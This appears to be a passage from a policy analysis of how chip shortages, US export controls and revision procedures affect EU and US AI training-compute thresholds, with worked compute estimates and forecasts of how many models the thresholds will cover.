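Rented compute also helps large developers. When demand for its coding tool outgrew its computing capacity in 2026, Anthropic leased more than 300 megawatts from SpaceX in a deal worth up to $45 billion. Based on the power figures in the earlier section, 300 megawatts could run about 218,000 H100s. If they all worked on one training run, they could reach 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Smaller companies can't rent on this scale, and multi-year contracts and advance payments make renting harder for them when chips are scarce.

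A developer with fewer chips could train for longer, but it could then fall behind its competitors. Amodei described Anthropic's six-week delay as "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Halving the chips in the example would add more than 20 weeks to the training run. A developer near the threshold would probably choose a smaller run. The second premise is therefore true for developers that can only just reach 10^26 operations, and mostly false for companies at the frontier.

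This weakens the third step of the argument. Chip suppliers can affect which second-tier developers the law covers but have little effect on whether it covers the leaders. A single supplier has even less influence while others are willing to rent out chips. Meta considered giving chips to Anthropic and decided against it for the time being, but Anthropic got its capacity from SpaceX.

A supporter of compute thresholds can also object that the law is meant to find capable models, whichever company trains them. A weight limit protects a bridge just as well when lorries get cheaper and more drivers have to obey it. Similarly, if a shortage stops a company from training a model with 10^26 operations, there is no such model for the law to miss. On this view, the law should cover fewer models in a shortage and more in a glut.

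The weight-limit comparison suits California better than the EU. California wants to know about models that might contribute to a catastrophe, and cheaper chips don't make such a model any safer. The EU's definition compares models with the most advanced ones, so a chip glut would put more models above 10^25 that don't meet it. The Commission would have to handle their notifications and any exemption requests.

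The comparison also assumes that the weight needed to damage the bridge stays the same, but the number of operations needed to train an AI model to a given capability keeps falling. At $4 an hour, the developer with $150 million might train a model with 5.4 × 10^25 operations. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, then in about eight months that much compute will produce a model as capable as a 10^26 model is today, and the American laws still won't cover it. A shortage therefore delays capable models only briefly, but it can keep them below the threshold. The delay is shorter if the shortage also makes developers work harder on efficiency.

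Efficiency gains also outweighed the price rise. H100 contract prices rose 60% in a year, but at the same 2.5-fold yearly efficiency gain, matching a given model took 60% less compute. The cost of training a model of fixed capability therefore fell by about 36% during the shortage.

Compute thresholds are robust in the sense that the same model always gets the same legal treatment at a given date, because the count doesn't depend on the price or owner of the chips. But they don't let a regulator predict well how many models the law will cover, with or without supply shocks. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* starts from an estimate of the world's total supply of AI compute, divides it among models of different sizes, and forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, which dates the first such model to February 2025, projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more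 than 200 by the start of 2030. A shortage that cut the world's chip stock by 30% would be small compared with the threefold range in the first forecast.

Lawmakers would find it hard to improve on a fixed threshold by adjusting it to expected chip prices. SemiAnalysis notes that until late 2025 most observers expected H100 rents to keep falling as newer chips arrived, but rents rose instead. Opinion may change again. Ganglani reports that on the day SK Hynix predicted a shortage lasting until 2030, its shares were down just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending. A threshold stated in money would depend even more directly on these prices, since $100 million buys half as much compute when the price of a chip-hour doubles.

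## Export controls and the models trained under them

A chip shortage raises prices for everyone, but an export control keeps chips from particular buyers, and the government that imposes it can change the terms at short notice. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the fastest AI chips to China. It identifies those chips with a second kind of compute threshold, which applies to a chip's speed rather than the number of operations in a training run. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department branch that licenses exports, has changed this threshold or its scope several times. Each change has affected how much training Chinese companies can do, and therefore which of them can reach the thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in European law and 10^26 FLOP in Californian law, even without any amendment to those laws.

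### How the rules rate a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, and it is multiplied by 2 because each step is counted as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A chip's TPP is its advertised peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts.

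The other measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable die area is the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies that use non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, as all recent AI chips do.

Nvidia's H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,824. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a die of the same size but a peak of only 148 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368 and its density is 2.9. The H20 falls just outside the 2023 rule for data-centre chips.

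| TPP of the chip | Density at which the rule applies |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Below 1,600 | None |

If the H20 were 2% faster, its TPP would pass 2,400, and its density of 2.9 would be far over the 1.6 limit that applies above that level.

Density matters because a designer could otherwise avoid the rule by splitting a fast chip into several slower ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,956, which is below 4,800, and a customer could buy four. But the smaller chip's density would still be 19.4, so the rule would still apply. A tenth of an H100, with a TPP of 1,582, would fall outside the rule, but the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

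### Chips built to fit the limit

The original rule of October 2022 applied to a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. It had no density test. Nvidia made the A800 and the H800 by slowing the links of its two restricted chips and leaving their arithmetic unchanged.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
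|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | Permitted | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | Permitted | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | Permitted | Permitted |

Slower links reduce training compute only if the chips spend more time waiting for data. DeepSeek's H800s ran at about 40% utilisation, which was ordinary for a large run. A Chinese developer with H800s could therefore perform almost as many operations in a month as an American developer with the same number of H100s.

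In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with one for density (National Law Review, 2023). Its reason, quoted in Export Compliance Daily, was that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training. The new rule also covered more countries, and it let exporters of chips in the less powerful bands notify the government instead of applying for a full licence. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls this notification option a "grey zone", in which BIS could review a chip that met the letter of the limits but defeated their purpose.

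Swanson and Tobin report in *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* that Washington took about a year to correct the rules, and that Chinese companies bought heavily in the meantime. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser at the research organisation RAND, told them that DeepSeek would have found it harder to produce its model if Washington had restricted the H800 sooner. Welch and Schneider (2024), in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, also call the 2023 update late, though they praise it for closing the main loopholes in the chip rules.

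The H20 exposed a different weakness in the measure. TPP counts arithmetic, but a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 (about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350). The H20 was therefore poor for pre-training but good for answering users or generating practice answers in reinforcement learning. This suited Chinese companies well. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that the restrictions hurt them most when serving customers, and that slow replies and dropped connections were common. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July.

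BIS changed its policy on direct sales again on 15 January 2026. It had presumed that it would refuse licences for the most advanced chips, but it now reviews applications for some of them, including Nvidia's H200, case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters must certify, among other things, that US supply is sufficient and that a third party in the United States has tested the chips. The test now includes memory bandwidth, and the Compute Law Blog gives the limits as a TPP under 21,000 and bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with the same TPP as the H100 and bandwidth of 4,800, but its successor, the B200, has a TPP of 36,000 and does not. One licensed H200 gives a Chinese developer as much peak arithmetic as nearly seven H20s.

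### From selling chips to renting them out

A company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent it in another country. BIS addressed this in the 2023 rule by asking for comments on whether it should regulate cloud customers who train large models, and suggested training compute as one possible trigger. It also asked about exempting chips with a built-in restriction, such as one that let up to 256 of them work together but limited their outside traffic to one gigabyte per second. Customers could then train small and medium models on the chips but not very large ones.

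In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also applied a training-compute threshold to exports for the first time, requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Open-weight models were exempt because anyone can download them. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the changes.

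That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally remove it, including the control on model weights, until November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold for moving models between countries was therefore formally in place for almost two years but never constrained a developer.

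Meanwhile, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought unusually large numbers of American chips and rented many of them to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes imports to these countries rising as direct sales to China became harder. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) notes that, according to guidance BIS published in May 2026, the older licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies still applied to chips sold to them in any country. It was unclear whether the requirement also applied to renting chips.

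The interim rule of 19 November 2026 covers renting explicitly. A supplier needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. Twelve million TPP is the combined rating of about 750 H100s. Chips already installed can become subject to the rule if their use changes, and operators that were already providing this much computing power have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI", for superintelligence, is the term that the rule uses for AI.)

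A data centre can't avoid the limit by dividing chips between connected sites, because "linked data centers", which work as one pooled resource, count together (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The rule also covers a foreign customer that trains models for a Chinese company. Suppliers must be able to show what checks the data centre makes on its customers, and if the data centre won't provide this information, the law presumes the supplier knows about the forbidden use. Companies that use the chips only to recommend products or content can claim an exemption.

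The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file monthly reports. It does not change the tests for individual chips (Greenberg Traurig, *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

The rule may not survive in court. BIS now says that selling Chinese companies most of a data centre's computing power has needed a licence since 2023. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill that would have given it this power, which weakens its claim that it already had it. If a court struck the rule down, Chinese companies could rent large clusters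 again, and more of their models might exceed the European threshold.

### What a speed limit does to a training total

The American rule restricts computing speed, while the EU and the states set thresholds on total computation. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 bits gives a peak of 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10^17) operations per second. A developer renting exactly that much, at the 40% utilisation of the earlier examples, would perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second and take 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. The table compares this with other clusters at the same utilisation.

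| Cluster | Combined TPP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 H100s, the remote-access limit | 12 million | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 10,000 H20s | 24 million | 196 days | 5.4 years |
| 2,048 H800s, the size DeepSeek used for V3 | 32 million | 141 days | 3.9 years |
| 10,000 A100s | 50 million | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| 20,000 H100s | 316 million | 14 days | 145 days |

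A developer that stays within the remote-access limit can't realistically reach the American threshold, and can reach the European one only with a run of more than a year. It could halve that time by training in 8 bits at the same utilisation, because the European count, unlike TPP, ignores precision. Even the cluster that DeepSeek used in 2024 would need a licence today if a Chinese company rented it in a foreign data centre.

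The limit is less strict for work that doesn't need one large cluster. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres. Pre-training a model across them would be difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but each site could generate practice answers for reinforcement learning on its own. This gap in the limit may matter more as post-training takes a larger share of compute.

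Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, shows how directly the rule can affect coverage. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents its training compute, prefers foreign providers, and scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At Nebius's price of $8.50 an hour for a B200, a Blackwell chip, $150 million would buy about 18 million chip-hours, or roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If Moonshot had used a fifth of that compute to train one model and offered the model in Europe, it would have had to notify the Commission.

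Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. Moonshot expects the interval between releases to double if it loses all its overseas compute, so K4 might not arrive until mid-2027, according to a person familiar with its operations. That person also said that the compute available in China couldn't make up the difference. The company has been looking for capacity in Europe, but the rule applies there too if the chips are American.

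The longer interval suggests that Moonshot would rather train a large model late than a small one on time. In that case the export rule would delay the model's coverage but not prevent it, since a run at half the speed for twice as long uses the same total compute. The delay still puts the company at a serious disadvantage. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the effective compute of the largest models grows about tenfold a year, so a model that arrives six months late competes with models that have about three times its effective compute.

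Other customers can still rent the chips that Chinese companies no longer can. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, citing Bloomberg, reports spare computing capacity in the region since the rules tightened. Operators with idle chips have a reason to cut their prices, and a developer in India or Europe may then be able to afford a training run that it couldn't before. A ban on renting to Chinese companies can therefore lower the number of Chinese models above 10^25 and raise the number from elsewhere.

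This makes the argument from outside supply stronger for Chinese developers than for American ones. A single decision by the US government can determine whether a leading Chinese company reaches 10^26, while a market shortage barely affects whether the leading American companies do. The EU would have to regulate the Chinese company's model but has no say in that decision.

### How much compute Chinese models use

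For 2025, the best evidence comes from developers that published their models' designs. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training compute by the architecture method. That is nearly as much as DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Both models used less than half the compute set by the European threshold, yet Mint reports that Kimi K2 beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on coding tests and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on tests of science knowledge.

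There seem to be no reliable public totals of training compute for the leading Chinese models of 2026, but their sizes allow a rough estimate. Zhipu, also called Z.AI, designed its delayed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters, and in November it released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion. If both models use about 5.5% of their parameters for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, and Zhipu trains each on 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as DeepSeek used, GLM-5.5 would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP and GLM-5.4 about 7 × 10^24. These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but they show how a developer can be left selling a model below the European threshold while it waits for the chips to train one above it.

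Training a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model in four months would take about 7,200 H100s at 40% utilisation. Together those chips have 115 million TPP, nearly ten times the remote-access limit. Zhipu had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but a source told Reuters that the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot and Alibaba rely most on chips rented in overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers mix Nvidia chips with domestic ones, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei, whose Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative. Operations on Ascend chips count towards training thresholds just as those on Nvidia chips do, so if Huawei can supply enough of them, American export controls will lose much of their influence over which Chinese models reach 10^25 operations. Triolo expects it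 to become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

### Whether scarcity made the models efficient

Many people concluded from DeepSeek's success that a shortage of chips had forced Chinese researchers to learn to train strong models with little compute. Swanson and Tobin wrote that the export restrictions "appear to have accelerated" such efforts, and Mint credited the companies' "relentless focus on efficiency" for several breakthroughs. If this is right, export controls weaken compute thresholds elsewhere by encouraging capable models that need fewer than 10^25 operations.

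The claim is plausible but conflates two kinds of efficiency. A developer can get more operations out of each chip-hour or more capability out of each operation, but only the second helps a strong model stay below a compute threshold.

The best-documented responses to American export rules got more computation out of the available chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that let the H800s keep calculating while data travelled over their slower links, and they did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits. Both measures saved time and money, but they also let DeepSeek perform more operations on the chips it had, which brings a model closer to 10^25 FLOP.

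DeepSeek-V3 got its low training-compute count mainly from its mixture-of-experts design, which leaves most of the model's parameters idle for any one token. A shortage of chips is a good reason to choose this design, but companies not subject to export controls have used it too. Google published very large models of this type in 2021, and the French company Mistral released one in 2023.

A lack of chips also did not force DeepSeek to stop where it did. Pre-training took about 54 days on 2,048 chips, and the same cluster could have reached 10^25 FLOP in less than five months. DeepSeek may have needed the chips for other projects, which is a form of scarcity, but a company with twice as many might have made the same choice. This argument does not extend to the American threshold, which the cluster would have needed almost four years to reach.

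DeepSeek also had more chips than a single training run suggests. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said it was one of a handful of Chinese companies with at least 10,000 A100s by 2021, before the restrictions began. At 40% utilisation, that many A100s can perform about 3.9 × 10^25 operations a year, roughly twelve times DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, claimed without proof that DeepSeek also had about 50,000 H100s. Swanson and Tobin found no evidence that it had used smuggled chips.

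DeepSeek's chip stockpile is important because efficient methods come from experiments, and the compute they use isn't counted in a model's official total. On this account, DeepSeek-V3 used so little compute partly because DeepSeek had plenty of chips for research.

Efficiency was also rising outside China. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, though this is one of its least certain figures. If the estimate is right, the usual efficiency gains of 2.5 to 3.5 times a year would have cut the compute needed to match GPT-4 to between 2 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute falls in that range. DeepSeek-V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek probably beat the trend, but by less than the headlines implied. American companies with far more chips were making similar savings, as OpenAI did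 with GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b.

Distillation may explain some of the rest. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be 400 billion tokens, which is far too few for pre-training but a lot for post-training. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1% of the European threshold.

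Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, claimed Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with distilled American models on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture.

Recent delays are some evidence against Moonshot's account. The Business Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that stronger safeguards against distillation have slowed both Moonshot and Zhipu, and that Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. If the Chinese labs owed their efficiency mainly to their own methods, losing access to Claude's answers should not have slowed them much. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards to affect post-training, and so the smaller releases between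 flagship models, while limits on rented chips affect the large pre-training runs.

The capability gap offers a rough test of the scarcity claim. Epoch AI put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware. With effective compute at the frontier growing tenfold a year, a lag of that length corresponds to having a third to a quarter of the effective compute. A Chinese lab that used a quarter of the American leaders' training compute, with methods no better than theirs, would be about that far behind. There would be better methods for scarcity to explain only if the lab had used much less than a quarter, and the developers haven't published the compute totals needed to check.

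Chip scarcity probably did make Chinese companies use their chips more carefully, and it may have pushed them towards mixture-of-experts designs a little sooner. But it is unlikely to be the main reason that strong models exist below 10^25 FLOP. Better methods spread to every developer, so relaxing the export controls would not remove those models, and might add some Chinese ones above the threshold. Chan proposes judging the next generation by models trained entirely on Chinese chips. The test would be cleaner if the developers also published their models' active parameters and training tokens, as DeepSeek did.

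## Changing the number

BIS has rewritten its chip limits several times since 2022, but no government has yet changed a training-compute threshold that was in force. The AI Act, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act each include a procedure for reviewing their thresholds, and the procedures differ in who decides, on what grounds, and whether the number can fall as well as rise.

### Who can change each threshold

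| Threshold | Who can change it | Direction | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | Technical progress, so that the threshold reflects the state of the art |
| EU, 10^23 FLOP | The Commission, by revising its guidelines | Up or down | Technical progress |
| California, 10^26 operations | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | New evidence, scientific literature and accepted standards |
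| FRONTIER Act (not law), 10^26 operations | An Under Secretary of Commerce, by regulation | Up only | Which models present catastrophic risk, given efficiency, costs and inflation |

Article 51(3) of the European Union's *AI Act* makes the Commission responsible for amending the 10^25 threshold in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it writes after consulting experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months in which either can block the act, and either can extend that period by another three months. A delegated act adopted in early December 2026 would take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, and perhaps not until June.

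In California only the legislature can change the number. The California Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must align with any definition in federal law as far as SB 53's purposes allow, besides favouring definitions that are simple, verifiable by outsiders and clear before training starts. It collected public comments until 1 June 2026. In August the register entry for the report, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed.

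An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September hearing analysis, legislators replaced this power with the yearly report, among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". This makes updates slower because California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would probably not change the threshold before January 2028. New York and Illinois wrote 10^26 into their own statutes and would have to amend them separately.

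### From 10^22 to 10^23

The only European compute threshold that has changed so far did so while it was still a draft. The AI Act doesn't specify how much compute makes a model "general-purpose", and its preamble says only that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", should count. In April 2025 the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed combining the two conditions into a single compute threshold, since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training tokens. It suggested 10^22 FLOP, which it described as typical for models with a billion parameters. The final guidelines, published three months later, raised the threshold to 10^23 FLOP.

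The change from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP raises the amount of training data that counts as large. By the architecture method, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on fewer than 17 trillion tokens, so few models with only a billion parameters are likely to reach the final threshold.

The draft also had a much stricter rule for updates. If a provider used more than a third of 10^22 FLOP to modify its own model, the result would have counted as a distinct model needing its own documentation. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, about 15 billion tokens of fine-tuning would have reached that threshold. The final guidelines instead treat everything built on one large pre-training run as the same model.

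The tenfold increase still left many models in scope. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might be. The guidelines aren't binding, so the Commission could make the change quickly, without agreement from Parliament or the Council, and a court could read the Act differently.

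### The increase-only rule

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the American compute threshold by regulation, without a vote in Congress. The Under Secretary could also raise the revenue and spending tests, but could not lower any of them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result with reasons. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule and would not cancel duties that had already arisen.

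The bill also directs the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account, among other things, "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since they let developers reach the same dangerous capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would have to fall to 4 × 10^25 after one year and 1.6 × 10^25 by the first two-year review to keep covering models as capable as today's 10^26 models. But an Under Secretary who reached that conclusion could not lower the threshold, only announce that no increase was warranted.

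The other criteria give some support for raising the threshold. Cheaper hardware and inflation bring more companies above 10^26, but the bill's revenue and spending tests already spare small companies its heavier duties. A better reason is that if models of a certain size turn out to be harmless after years of use, regulators can stop watching them. Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI expect this to happen to some large models. In their comments on the report that later shaped SB 53, they also expect efficiency gains and distillation to make some models below a threshold worth covering (Arnold and Bernardo 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). If a review can only raise the threshold, Congress will have to act to cover those smaller models.

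The restriction, which the bill doesn't explain, is probably meant to stop an agency from extending the law to companies that Congress never intended to regulate. Arnold and Bernardo consider that worry understandable, but would address it by writing the law's purpose into the updating power, such as by limiting updates to models that are the most advanced in some domain or that materially increase a named risk. The FRONTIER Act already has such a limit, because it requires the thresholds to track catastrophic risk. A further ban on lowering them gives companies more certainty, but it prevents the correction that rising efficiency is most likely to require.

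The 180-day delay is also poorly suited to raising the threshold. Companies need notice when a new rule gives them duties, and 180 days would be enough to finish the 145-day run in the earlier example before a lower threshold applied. Raising the threshold removes duties, so the delay mostly keeps companies under the old ones for longer.

### Forecasts of how many models will be covered

Coverage also changes when a threshold is left alone, because more companies can afford large runs each year. The most detailed public forecast is *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning. They start with the compute available for all AI work and assume it grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assume that developers spend 40% of this compute on training released models in 2025 and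 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

They then divide the training compute between models of different sizes. In 2023 about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and most of the rest went to models in the next tenfold band down. They assume that this pattern will continue and that the largest run will use between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. The program draws models at random until it has used up the compute in each band, and repeats this 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

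| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's counts and projections are broadly consistent with these figures. In mid-April 2025 it counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months. At that rate, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, above Kumar and Manning's median but within their range. For 10^26, Epoch AI projected about 30 models at the start of 2027, slightly more than their median of 24. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources, because Kumar and Manning built their forecast on Epoch AI's database.

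They also tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its 90% range. This is a weak test, because they had already used data from those years to choose the model's settings. The 3.4-fold growth rate includes an assumption that looks too generous, that the share of the world's AI chips doing AI work for developers rises 1.5-fold each year. Four years of that would multiply the share by five, which is possible only if it began below 20%. On the other hand, the database leaves out models that few people cite or use, so the counts are probably too low.

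The Commission also has fewer regulatory files to handle than there are models. Some models never go on sale in Europe, image and video generators may not count as general-purpose, and the Commission treats versions from one pre-training run as a single model. In October 2026 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that it had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including American and Chinese ones, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The list may leave out some providers above 10^25, but it suggests that the Commission deals with far fewer companies than the model counts imply.

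### A threshold that follows the largest run

Kumar and Manning also test a threshold that updates automatically. Every three months, for example, a regulator could identify the largest model trained so far, then cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

On their forecast, about 14 to 16 new models a year would exceed this threshold from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of roughly 6 to 35. For the fixed 10^25 threshold, the median forecast is about 32 new models in 2026 and 48 in 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing much more easily if the count stayed near 15 a year.

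However, the forecast is steady largely because of its assumptions. Suppose the largest run uses 16% of the year's training compute, about the middle of the assumed range, and the runs within a factor of ten of it together use 90%. If those runs average two-fifths of the size of the largest, there are 0.9 ÷ (0.16 × 0.4), or about 14, of them. The total supply of compute cancels out, so the count stays at about 14 however fast supply grows. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, which is fairly stable but less so than the forecast.

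A moving threshold would adapt better to changes in chip supply. When chips were plentiful, the leading developers would train larger models and the threshold would rise with them. If a shortage held back the largest runs, the threshold would stay where it was. But each developer's duties would then depend on what its richest competitor did. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest training run and one company trained a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26. A new model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would then be exempt from duties that had applied to an identical model a month earlier.

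That matters less under the EU's relative definition than under California's law, which targets catastrophic risk. A moving threshold would also increase the effect of American export controls, because the companies with the most chips would set the threshold and Chinese developers with fewer would tend to fall below it.

Regulators would also have to know the size of the largest run. Outside estimates of a well-documented model can be wrong by a factor of three either way, so a run estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP could put the threshold anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. The EU could demand the figure from the provider, but not easily from a company that sells nothing in Europe or uses its largest model only internally. A developer planning a six-month run couldn't be sure whether the run would finish above or below the threshold. California's department has to favour tests that give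 an answer before training begins, and this one would fit that requirement poorly unless the law fixed each run's threshold on its first day.

### The European debate

In a paper dated 20 January 2025, before the systemic-risk duties had started, the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold by 2 August that year (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, Germany was also calling for a higher number, and both governments wanted to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, combined with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and wanted to keep the question separate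 from its wider simplification of digital rules.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that left the 10^25 compute threshold unchanged. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the package "misses critical opportunities to raise the outdated compute threshold". The final law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The published summary of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists changes including delays to the rules for high-risk systems and less paperwork for smaller companies, but no new compute threshold.

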